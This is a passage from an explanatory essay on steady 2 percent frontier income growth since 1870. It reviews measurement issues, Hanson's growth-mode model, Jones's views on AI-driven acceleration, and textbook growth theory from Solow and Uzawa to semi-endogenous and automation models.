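# Steady 2 percent growth at the technological frontier since 1870 and what it implies about the next growth mode

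## What has grown at 2 percent, and how it is measured

Income per person in the United States rose almost seventeenfold between 1870 and 2014, from about $3,000 a year to more than $50,000 in 2009 prices, according to the survey *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015). That is an average growth rate of just under 2 percent a year, which doubled incomes about every 35 years.

Income per person here means real gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything the economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by the population. Total output equals total income because whatever buyers pay for output becomes someone's wage, profit or rent.

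On an ordinary chart, growth at a constant percentage rate appears as an ever steeper curve. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. If income starts at y₀ and grows at rate g, then after t years ln y = ln y₀ + gt, which is a straight line with slope g. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, plots the American data through 2022 this way and notes how closely they follow a line with a slope of 2 percent.

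The American line matters beyond America because the United States usually represents the frontier, meaning the economy or economies with the highest productivity at a given time. A country behind the frontier can grow by copying methods already used elsewhere, while the leader mostly has to wait for new ones. But DeLong's textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* ranks British living standards and industrial productivity first in the world from 1800 to 1900, so the United States was still partly catching up during the first thirty years of the line.

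### Output per person, per hour and per unit of input

Output per person can rise because an hour of work yields more or because people work more hours:

output ÷ people = (output ÷ hours) × (hours ÷ people)

The growth rates of the two terms on the right add up to approximately the growth rate of the term on the left. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon 2018) reports that from 1920 to 1970 output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year and hours per person fell 0.36 percent a year, so output per person grew 2.46 percent a year. From 1970 to 2006 hours per person did not change, largely because more women took paid jobs, and both output measures grew 1.75 percent a year. From 2006 to 2016 output per hour grew 0.97 percent a year and hours per person fell 0.62 percent, so output per person grew only 0.35 percent. Gordon's population figures cover everyone up to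 1950 and only people aged 16 and over after that, so these rates do not line up exactly with Jones's.

Output per hour worked is labour productivity. Economists split its growth further with an equation for the whole economy, usually

Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), H is hours worked adjusted for workers' skills, and α is a number around one third. A rise in capital per hour worked is capital deepening: the same worker gets a bigger excavator. Whatever growth remains after allowing for capital and skilled labour goes to A, total factor productivity (TFP), the usual proxy for technology. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is a residual, and it also picks up changes in how well an economy allocates its resources, as well as errors in all the other series.

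Two conventions for this accounting give different answers from the same data. Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both grow 2 percent a year and skills don't change. With α at one third, the usual method attributes 0.67 points to capital deepening and 1.33 to TFP. But firms add much of that capital only because better technology makes it worth buying. Jones therefore counts capital's contribution only when capital grows faster than output, which attributes all 2 points to TFP. For American private business from 1948 to 2013, he finds that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year, with 2.0 points from TFP, 0.3 from a more skilled workforce and 0.1 from capital (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The total is above 2 percent partly because it excludes government, where statisticians assume almost no productivity growth.

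### How much the rate varies

The average conceals a fair amount of movement. These are Jones's rates for GDP per person, with the doubling time that each implies:

| Period | Growth per year (%) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 | 34 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 | 40 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 | 31 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06 | 34 |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16 | 32 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 | 28 |
| 1973–2007 | 1.93 | 36 |
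| 1973–1995 | 1.82 | 38 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 | 33 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 | 28 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 | 41 |

To compare long-run growth before and after 1929, Jones measures from one business-cycle peak to another so that a recession at either end does not distort the rate. This matters most around the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years and then passed its old peak by 1939.

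A difference of half a percentage point in growth is hard to see on the logarithmic chart, yet fifty years at 1.76 percent multiply income by 2.4, and fifty years at 2.23 percent multiply it by 3.0. The blog Nintil demonstrates the problem with an invented exponential series that includes random noise, several temporary surges and a growth rate that rises by a tenth in 1950. A plain exponential still appears to fit it. Similarly, American population growth has halved over the period, but population also looks close to a straight line on a log scale. Formal tests are therefore needed to tell whether the slope has changed. The chart does show that growth has not averaged as little as 1 percent or as much as 4 percent over any long stretch since 1870.

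### Where the early figures come from

Official American estimates begin in 1929. For earlier years Jones uses the series of the economic historian Angus Maddison, who took the American numbers from other scholars' reconstructions. Rhode and Sutch describe how those reconstructions were made in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*. Simon Kuznets, and later his students John Kendrick and Robert Gallman, used the federal censuses of agriculture and manufacturing to build benchmarks for every tenth year, then filled in the years between with whatever annual series they could find. Kuznets thought the annual figures for the first two decades were too unreliable to publish, and Gallman never published his. Rhode and Sutch report that most specialists regard every annual estimate before 1909 as "work in progress".

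Some of the smoothness in one widely used GDP series comes from an assumption. Williamson explains in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that the pre-1909 figures for farm output and the value of housing were constructed to grow at constant rates between benchmarks. He advises against using the data for sophisticated time-series analysis. Averages over several decades are safer because they depend on the benchmarks.

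An error in the starting level would affect the long-run average less than the comparison between growth before and after 1929. If the true figure for 1870 were a fifth lower than the recorded one, growth from 1870 to 2014 would be only about 0.15 percentage points higher. But growth from 1870 to 1929 would be about 2.1 percent instead of 1.76, and most of the apparent speed-up after 1929 would disappear.

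The correction for inflation is another source of doubt about the whole record. DeLong compares how long an average worker had to work to buy various goods in 1895 and in 1997. A bicycle fell from 260 hours to 7.2 and a Steinway piano from 2,400 to about 1,108, while a silver teaspoon rose from 26 to 34. Antibiotics could not be bought at all in 1895. Any single growth rate has to average over these differences, and DeLong reports that many economists think the official method understates growth by about 1 percentage point a year. If that error were constant, true growth would be faster than measured growth but just as steady. Gordon (2016) argues that the error was not constant, because GDP missed more of the value of new goods before 1970 than after. If he is right, true growth has slowed more than measured growth.

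Growth was slower before 1870, though estimates of how much slower vary widely. DeLong estimates that American output per worker grew perhaps 0.5 percent a year from 1800 to 1870, compared with 1.6 percent from 1870 to 1929. David (1996), in *Real Income and Economic Welfare Growth in the Early Republic*, finds that output per person grew 0.9 percent a year before the Civil War and attributes more than half of that to longer hours, which implies that output per hour grew less than half a percent a year. Nintil's averages from Maddison's data, 1.76 percent since 1800 and 1.95 percent since 1870, imply about 1.4 percent a year from 1800 to 1870.

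The date of the change is also less certain than charts that start in 1870 suggest. Rhode and Sutch report that, in Gallman's figures, output per person grew about 1.7 percent a year in the two decades before the Civil War, the same rate as in the standard series from 1869 to 1929. Their own reconstruction has almost no growth from 1800 to 1820 and a sharp take-off somewhere between 1810 and 1830, and they call such estimates "quite fragile". On this evidence, 1870 is when better data begin and a convenient year to start a chart, but the American economy may have reached something near its modern growth rate a generation earlier.

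### Frontier income and world output

Income per person at the frontier has grown at 2 percent. It is often confused with total world output, which also grows when there are more people and when poor countries catch up. In the United States, population growth of about 1.5 percent a year brings total GDP growth to roughly 3.5 percent. Over the past thousand years, according to the OECD Development Centre's summary of Maddison's work in *The World Economy*, world population rose 22-fold and income per person 13-fold, which together raised output nearly 300-fold, with population accounting for more than half of the growth.

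DeLong's estimates of world population and of GDP per person, multiplied together, give these growth rates. The early rows rest on scattered evidence.

| Period | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) | World output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1800 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1950–1975 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 1975–2000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

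Growth in world output rose for centuries, peaked in the third quarter of the twentieth century and then slowed. Population growth rose and fell with it, but slower population growth after 1975 accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 1.4-point drop. Most of the rest reflects slower growth in output per person, after the years in which Western Europe and Japan had been closing the gap with the United States. Growth in American income per person fell much less, from 2.50 percent a year to 1.82. The long acceleration that ended around 1970 is therefore a feature of world output, while American income per person was already growing at a nearly steady rate in 1900.

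Over a longer period, growth in frontier incomes has also accelerated. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones puts growth in income per person at 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. This sequence may consist of growth modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate, separated by changes in that rate. Or it may be one continuous process of hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with the level of output, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the rate doubles whenever the level doubles, and the first doubling takes 35 years, the next takes 17.5 and the one after that 8.75. The entire infinite series of doublings would fit into 70 years, so no economy could follow that path for long. Three averages over such long periods cannot show which description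 is correct.

### Three readings of the line

Three readings of the record are in circulation, and Jones has at one time or another given reasons for each.

Some see modern frontier growth as a stable mode with a rate near 2 percent. On this view, each new general purpose technology sustains the rate without raising it. A general purpose technology is one, such as electricity or computing, that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Jones suggested in 2023 that the arrival of a new one every few decades may be what kept the trend going. Fifty more years of 2 percent growth would multiply income per person by 2.7.

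Others see the past 150 years of steady growth as a pause in a much longer acceleration, which could resume if something again made growth self-reinforcing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will do this, though he expects tasks that are hard to automate to delay the effect. This view implies growth above 2 percent and rising, but not a specific rate or date. For scale, steady growth of 4 percent would multiply income sevenfold in fifty years.

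On the remaining view, growth has held at 2 percent only because its inputs kept expanding, above all schooling and the share of people doing research, and those inputs cannot rise forever. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) makes this case. Jones estimated in 2023 that only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent come from population growth, the one source that could continue indefinitely if population kept growing. If the growth rate fell evenly from 2 percent to 0.3 percent over the next fifty years, income per person would rise by about 80 percent, compared with 16 percent if the rate fell to 0.3 percent immediately.

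## The view that steady growth is a stable mode

Charles Jones of Stanford and Robin Hanson of George Mason University both start from the observation that most great inventions do not change the growth rate. Jones has set out the case that growth will stay near 2 percent, though he is not fully convinced. Hanson thinks growth stays steady for long periods and very rarely jumps to a much higher rate.

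### Inventions that left the rate unchanged

Thomas Edison was just beginning to experiment with electric lighting in the 1870s, and fifty years later electrification had transformed factories and cities. The past 150 years also brought the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, vacuum tubes, antibiotics, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. Yet "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate", Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, as quoted on Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. Jones adds that many of them automated part of research, for instance through better scientific instruments. This matters because the usual argument for expecting AI to affect growth more is that it can do research.

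Computing is the hardest technology to explain for anyone who expects spectacular technologies to produce spectacular growth. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Taylor wonders what someone who foresaw this in 1970 would have predicted for American economic growth. That person probably would not have expected it to stay at 2 percent.

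In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones explains the steady growth rate by arguing that ideas get harder to find. An economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns, and it needed the next big idea to stay on trend. On this account, AI may be one more such idea. Growth would slow without it, and with it the 2 percent trend might last another fifty years.

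Suppose, for illustration, that a new general purpose technology arrives every 30 years and each one eventually raises income per person by 80 percent. Growth then averages ln(1.8) ÷ 30, or about 2 percent a year, and the trend stays steady even though each technology has an enormous effect. But if technologies arrived every 15 years, or each multiplied income by 3.2 instead of 1.8, growth would average about 4 percent. So the argument holds only if the size of the gains and the gaps between them have stayed roughly in balance for 150 years, and the list of inventions doesn't explain why they would. Slow adoption does account for the absence of sudden jumps, because electricity and computers each took about half a century to change the economy, so their effects overlapped and smoothed one another out. But a run of larger technologies would still have raised the average.

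Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will raise growth, and he does not base his own forecast on the trend. In the 2025 talk he described another stretch of 2 percent growth as the worst case. He reasons that new ideas have always depended on the number of people looking for them, and that machines that can do all cognitive work would remove that limit. He had also watched an OpenAI model solve in five minutes a problem that took him an hour or two at the whiteboard. He expects the change to take roughly 25 years, and in the model he built with Christopher Tonetti, growth accelerates only slowly.

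### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson studies a different quantity, total world output, over a much longer period. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits him as the first to model output rather than population over such a span. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to AD 2000. Most of them come from DeLong, who estimated early output from population by assuming that income per person stayed close to subsistence, so for nearly all of its length the series is population data converted into output.

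The simplest model adds several exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others, and total growth then settles at its rate. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He had trouble saying what the 58-year term stood for, and it seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows.

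His preferred version therefore lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an old mode X₁ and a new mode X₂ as

Y = (X₁^a + X₂^a)^(1/a)

If a equals 1, Y is the sum of X₁ and X₂. The switch to the faster mode is sudden when a is large and very slow when a is close to zero. At any moment, the growth rate of Y is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of X₂^a ÷ (X₁^a + X₂^a) on the new one. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour. For the move from farming to industry, a is only 0.094. He reads this as a sign that farming and industry helped each other grow.

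| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | about 150 times (compared with animal brain size) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

The average error of this fit is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the growth modes, because Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only two or three.

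The account is consistent with Jones's list of inventions. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but Hanson argues that they almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. He treats writing, printing, steam engines, electricity and radio as events within a mode. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he noted that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. Only farming and industry changed the economy so thoroughly that total growth rose to match growth in the new activity.

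Each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than its predecessor. Hanson calculates that if this pattern repeats, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He estimates when this would happen by counting doublings. Hunting and farming each lasted for fewer doublings than industry has already had, so if industry were like them, the next mode would already have begun. Animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry lasts for that many doublings, the next mode would arrive around 2072.

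This is weak evidence for a date. The only comparison that puts the jump in the future by this method concerns the size of animal brains, not economic output. The doubling time also depends heavily on the choice of formula, since the plain sum of exponentials gives anything from 18 days to four years. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess but sees no strong reason why modes should follow a regular pattern. Hanson is also cautious, writing in the abstract of a later version of the paper that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

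Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* suggests that machines able to replace human labour could set off a jump in growth. Labour receives about 70 percent of world income, while land and energy receive little. Machines have so far mostly helped people do things that machines could not do alone, so slow population growth has limited economic growth. Machines able to do almost everything people do would remove that limit, because factories can make them as fast as the economy needs them. Hal Finney (2004), who circulated the essay on a mailing list, noted a tension with an earlier piece by Hanson. In that piece, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and that no single technology was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. The argument about labour resolves this tension only in part, because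 it explains why such machines would matter more than computers did but not why firms would adopt them any faster.

On Hanson's account, growth should look steady until shortly before a jump to a new mode. Even in his worked example of a gradual transition, world growth is 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043 and 50 percent in 2044. A century and a half of steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against a jump than against gradual acceleration.

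### The six-year doubling time

One claim from Hanson's model can be tested against two decades of data. He wrote in the 2004 essay that the move from farming to industry was still under way, and that the world was "slowly approaching" a doubling time of about six years, or growth of about 12 percent a year. At the time, output was doubling about every 15 years.

World growth has been nowhere near that. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives an average of 3.7 percent a year for 2000 to 2019 and about 3.4 percent for 2024 and 2025, which imply doubling times of 19 and 21 years. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reports that in October the IMF forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, after war had driven up energy prices.

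But 12 percent is the wrong rate to compare with actual growth, because Hanson said the economy would approach it slowly. With his fitted numbers, his formula puts a weight of 45 percent on the industrial rate in 2000 and 50 percent in 2020. That implies world growth of about 5.1 percent in 2000 and 5.7 percent in 2020, and a doubling time still around nine years in 2100. Actual growth fell short of this slower path too, but by a smaller margin. Output should have nearly tripled over the two decades to 2019, and it roughly doubled.

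Growth also fell when the model predicted it would rise. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2020) shows average growth of 4.1 percent for 2002 to 2011, and its yearly figures for 2012 to 2019 average about 3.4 percent. A later transition date would lower the growth that the model predicts for today, but the model would still predict a rise. The date is arguably the model's least reliable estimate. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the date moved from 2020 to about 2060, while the six-year doubling time hardly changed.

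A constant growth rate fits the data better. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, or an average of 3.7 percent a year, the same as the IMF's average for 2000 to 2019. The match is partly luck, since growth varied widely within the century. Still, growth since 2000 shows no sign of speeding up toward a doubling of output every six years.

The miss also weakens the forecast of the next mode, which starts from the six-year figure. If industry's true doubling time is about 19 years, the industrial economy grew only about 48 times faster than the farming economy. Another jump of 48-fold to 250-fold would cut the doubling time to between about four weeks and five months. That would still be a very large change, but two weeks was never a precise estimate. In 2004 Hanson also expected the next mode to arrive within seven more doublings, which he took to mean seventy years. At the growth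 rate of 2000 to 2019, seven doublings take about 133 years, which moves the outer limit from the 2070s to the 2130s.

### What four technologies can tell us

How strongly should Jones's list count against the next technology changing the rate? Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough number. If an event has happened s times in n trials, and every possible underlying frequency seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

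(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet count as four trials, and none of them changed the growth rate, then by Laplace's rule of succession the chance that the next general purpose technology will change it is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or one in six. This is only an illustration, because the rule assumes comparable, independent trials and these were not (the internet runs on semiconductors). The estimate also covers any change in growth, including a fall or a small rise from 2 to 2.5 percent.

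The answer also shifts a good deal with what one counts:

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Changes in the rate | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general purpose technologies | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The same four, if electricity raised the rate | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Electrification and eight later inventions, one by one | 9 | 0 | 9% |
| Ten famous innovations since language, plus farming and industry | 12 | 2 | 21% |
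| Technologies that can do research without people | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The second row is included because American growth was about half a point faster after 1929 than before, and electricity could be credited with the difference. The fourth uses ten innovations that Hanson says did not change growth and two that he thinks did. He says he could have named hundreds more, and with two hundred the chance would drop below 2 percent. Starting the count before 1870 does at least include the times when growth changed. Tom Davidson uses the same long history in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* to set out an "ignorance perspective". He argues that growth has been roughly constant since 1900 but rose greatly before that, so someone who trusts no particular explanation should give some probability to its rising again.

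The 50 percent in the last row is the rule's starting assumption, since there are no trials to change it. The disagreement is over whether AI belongs in that row or in the first. Jones's point about scientific instruments favours the first, since computers took over an immense amount of hand calculation and growth stayed the same. But people still had to do everything else in research, and their number still limited the flow of ideas. The record since 1870 applies in the same way to an AI system that does nine tenths of a research project but needs a person for the rest. It contains no precedent for a system that needs nobody. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the record applies should put the chance of a change at 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/2, or one in five, and someone who is 50 percent sure should put it at one in three.

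## Why growth theory treats exponential growth as normal

In most textbook models, growth settles down to a constant percentage rate. Economists kept those models partly because they reproduce the record since 1870, so the models give less independent reason to expect steady growth than they appear to.

### Kaldor's facts

In 1957 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a satisfactory model of growth must account for the "remarkable historical constancies" in the data (quoted in Smith 2019). Trammell and Korinek write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that Kaldor had looked only at Britain and the United States between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, but that others soon found similar patterns elsewhere in the industrial world.

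By 1961 Kaldor had a list of six "stylised facts", rough regularities that hold over long periods. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) summarises them. Labour productivity and capital per worker grow at sustained rates. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of national income going to capital and labour are all stable. Growth rates differ appreciably among fast-growing countries.

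Some of these facts follow from others. The return on capital equals capital's share of income divided by the ratio of capital to output, so it is constant if both of those are. If capital receives a third of income and the capital stock is worth three years of output, the return is about 11 percent before depreciation.

Kaldor offered the list as a starting point for building models. *Kaldor's Stylised Facts* (2017), an article in Acta Oeconomica, describes his 1961 essay as an implied attack on the neoclassical way of building them. Yet the neoclassical model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan captures the first five facts, which Jones and Romer count among its great accomplishments. Solow and Swan published in 1956, so they cannot have designed the model to fit Kaldor's list. But the list did influence later research, much of which, Trammell and Korinek report, stayed within frameworks that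 satisfy Kaldor's facts. Economists had reason to discard a model that didn't settle at a steady growth rate, so the steady growth in the models they kept is mostly a result of that selection.

These quantities were also less constant than the list implies. Smith describes an early test on American data for 1900 to 1953 that found significant trends in most of the supposedly constant ratios, with labour's share of income one of the two exceptions. A different choice of facts also leads to different models. Jones and Romer's updated list includes the acceleration of growth over thousands of years, which economists usually explain by a feedback between population and ideas.

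### Solow's balanced growth path

Solow's model shows how capital behaves when technology improves steadily. In its most common form, output is

Y = K^α × (E × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and E is the efficiency of each worker. Technology here is labour-augmenting: doubling E has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. Suppose E grows at rate g and the workforce at rate n, people invest a fixed share i of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. Let k be capital per effective worker, K ÷ (E × L). Then

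dk/dt = i × k^α − (n + g + d) × k

The first term is new investment. The second is the investment needed to keep k constant as capital wears out and the number of effective workers grows. Because α is below 1, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so new investment rises less than proportionally with k, while the investment needed rises proportionally. Therefore k rises when it is low, falls when it is high, and settles where the two terms are equal.

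Once k is constant, output per effective worker is constant too, so output per worker grows only because E grows, at rate g. Income per person also grows at g if the share of people who work stays the same. Capital per worker grows at the same rate, so the ratio of capital to output stays fixed at i ÷ (n + g + d). This is a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and consumption all grow at the same constant rate.

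Suppose α is one third, investment is 24 percent of output, the workforce grows 1 percent a year, efficiency grows 2 percent a year and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The capital stock is then worth three years of output, and income per person grows 2 percent a year. If investment rises permanently to 32 percent of output, growth in income per person jumps to 2.9 percent, then falls to 2.4 percent after 13 years and 2.2 percent after 26, and eventually returns to 2 percent. Income per person ends up about 15 percent higher than it would have been.

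The model explains part of the record, because in it an investment boom or a war that destroys factories changes the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. But this holds only if E keeps growing at a constant rate, which the model assumes. If g were 4 percent, income would grow just as smoothly at 4 percent. Trammell and Korinek call this an exogenous growth model because it takes the growth of technology as given, and they warn that near-constant growth is "not a fact of nature".

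### What Uzawa's theorem requires

Solow's model assumes labour-augmenting technology, and in 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that balanced growth nearly requires this assumption. Jones and Scrimgeour wrote a full statement and proof of this result in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2004) because they couldn't find a clear one in the literature.

Suppose that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and that each extra unit of either one adds less than the last. Suppose also that output per worker grows steadily while capital and labour each receive a constant, positive share of income. Then, along that path, all technical change must be equivalent to an increase in the number of workers.

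Capital grows faster than the workforce on a balanced growth path. If nothing else changed, machines would become more abundant relative to workers, and the return on an additional machine would fall. The return stays constant only if technology makes effective labour grow at the same rate as capital.

The theorem is easy to satisfy with Solow's formula. If machines become 4 percent more effective every year and α is one third, the formula gives the same output as if workers had become 2 percent more efficient. But the formula assumes that firms can substitute capital for labour fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates from several settings in which substitution is harder, and in that case the two kinds of progress have very different effects. With one convenient degree of difficulty, output is

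1 ÷ Y = 1 ÷ (M × K) + 1 ÷ (E × L)

where M is the effectiveness of machines. Hold effective labour at 1. If effective capital is also 1, output is 0.5. Raising effective capital to 10 lifts output to 0.91, and raising it to 100 lifts it only to 0.99. Capital's share of income meanwhile falls from 50 percent to 9 and then to 1. Improving machines in this way can't sustain growth, because output never gets past the limit that labour sets.

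This is awkward because much technical progress seems to consist of better machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that whether a better computer augments capital or labour is a long-standing question, and that much of the literature counts it as capital. In the 1960s several economists asked why progress should be purely labour-augmenting but, according to Jones and Scrimgeour, reached no clear answer. Irmen (2016), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, argues that in later models where firms choose what kind of technology to develop, the labour-augmenting result is mainly an artifact of the mathematics.

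Under Uzawa's theorem, growth can be balanced only if technology meets a demanding condition. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect steady growth, and it makes a century and a half of near-balance harder to explain.

### Where the growth rate comes from

Later models try to explain g itself through the discovery of ideas. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once someone has written it. For this reason, Jones argues, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per person. An idea production function describes how that stock grows:

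dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort (the number of researchers, or research spending deflated by researchers' wages) and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if λ is 0.5 they make only about 1.4 times as many. The exponent φ captures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if earlier ideas help researchers, as the microscope did, and negative if the easiest discoveries have already been made.

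Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of A = δ × S^λ × A^(φ−1)

For simplicity, let income per person rise in proportion to A. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ equals 1, so the last term drops out and growth is δ × S^λ. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate forever. If λ is 1 and a million researchers produce 2 percent growth, two million produce 4 percent. This is hard to reconcile with measured research effort, which has risen many times over without a matching rise in growth.

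When φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises unless research effort keeps increasing. The growth rate is constant only if S^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that

g = λ × (growth of S) ÷ (1 − φ)

This is the central formula of semi-endogenous growth theory. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) explain that growth in such a model depends on the growth of something outside technology, which in practice means population.

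Jones finds that American data are roughly consistent with φ = −2 if λ is 1. In that case, when research effort grows 1 percent a year, income per person grows a third of a percent a year. Sustaining income growth of 2 percent a year would require research effort to grow 6 percent a year, doubling about every 12 years.

The economy can take more than a century to reach the rate in this formula. Suppose research effort has been growing 6 percent a year and income per person 2 percent, and then growth in research effort drops to 1 percent. With the same exponents, income growth falls to 1 percent after about 22 years, 0.67 percent after 50 and 0.48 percent after a century, still above its eventual rate of about 0.33 percent. So even 150 years of growth near 2 percent wouldn't show that the economy can sustain that rate.

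Jones's estimate of φ is also closer to independent evidence than the models' steady growth is, because it uses data on research as well as on growth. A value near 1 would have supported the idea that constant research effort is enough for steady growth, but the estimate is far from 1.

### The knife edge

Romer's result requires φ to be exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because a small deviation in either direction eventually changes the outcome completely. The table shows what happens if research effort stays constant and growth starts at 2 percent a year.

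| φ | Growth after 50 years (%) | Growth after 150 years (%) | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.80 | Fades towards zero |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.54 | Fades towards zero |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.94 | Fades towards zero |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Stays at 2 percent |
| 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.06 | Becomes infinite after 5,000 years |
| 1.1 | 2.22 | 2.86 | Becomes infinite after 500 years |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | – | Becomes infinite after 100 years |

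The middle rows show that the objection depends on the time span. Over 150 years, any φ between about 0.97 and 1.03 would keep growth within roughly 0.2 percentage points of its starting rate, and a change that small would be hard to detect in historical data. A model with φ = 1 could therefore be a good approximation for a century and still be useless for predicting the distant future. This does not explain why φ should be so close to 1.

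The same problem arises when education drives growth. Robert Lucas built a model in 1988 in which people's skills grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much time they spend learning. Jones points out that this requires a child whose parents have twice as much human capital as another child's to learn twice as much per hour in school, and he writes that there is essentially no evidence for this. The model also implies that the rise in schooling over the twentieth century should have made growth accelerate, which it did not. If each extra year of school instead raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed percentage, more schooling lifts income but can't keep it growing once the years of schooling stop rising.

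Semi-endogenous theory avoids the condition on φ, since any value below 1 will do, but it needs research effort, and therefore population, to grow exponentially. Jones argues that this is a more natural assumption because living things reproduce in proportion to their number, while nothing comparable holds for machines or ideas. This is a good reason to write population growth as a percentage, but it doesn't make the percentage constant. In the United States, the rate has halved since the late nineteenth century. If population stops growing or falls, the formula no longer gives lasting growth.

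Another line of defence is to question how much the objection proves. Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that models in which innovation drives growth are more general than their exact assumptions suggest. Growiec (2010) traces the problem to exponential growth itself, because any model that can produce it must contain a condition of this kind. The working-paper version, *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, extends the result to other regular paths, including the S-shaped logistic curve. The need for exact conditions is therefore not a reason to prefer another neat curve to the exponential. The result also means that a tiny change in some parameter can overturn any such model's long-run forecast.

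Some economists use the knife edge as an objection to forecasts of explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) considers a model in which output is proportional to K^α. Growth is steady if α is exactly 1, fades if α is slightly lower and accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly higher. But this is a better objection to steady growth than to explosive growth, because only one value of α gives steady growth and every value above 1 gives an explosion. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose forecasts the post criticises, find runaway growth with α as low as 0.68, because new ideas add to the returns from capital. The post replies that the returns to extra AI researchers would also shrink. That might prevent an explosion, but only evidence about the size of the returns can settle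 whether it would.

### How continuing automation can keep growth balanced

Benjamin Jones and X. Liu published a model in 2024 that directly addresses the puzzle in Uzawa's theorem. In their model, progress comes from machines taking over more tasks and getting better at the tasks they already do. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise the result, automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it, and the two effects can cancel out to give a balanced growth path even when automation is far from complete.

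A simplified example shows how this works. Let machines do a share b of all tasks and people the rest. Every task is necessary, and the tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as capital and labour were in the earlier formula. If firms spread their machines and workers evenly over the tasks each performs, output is

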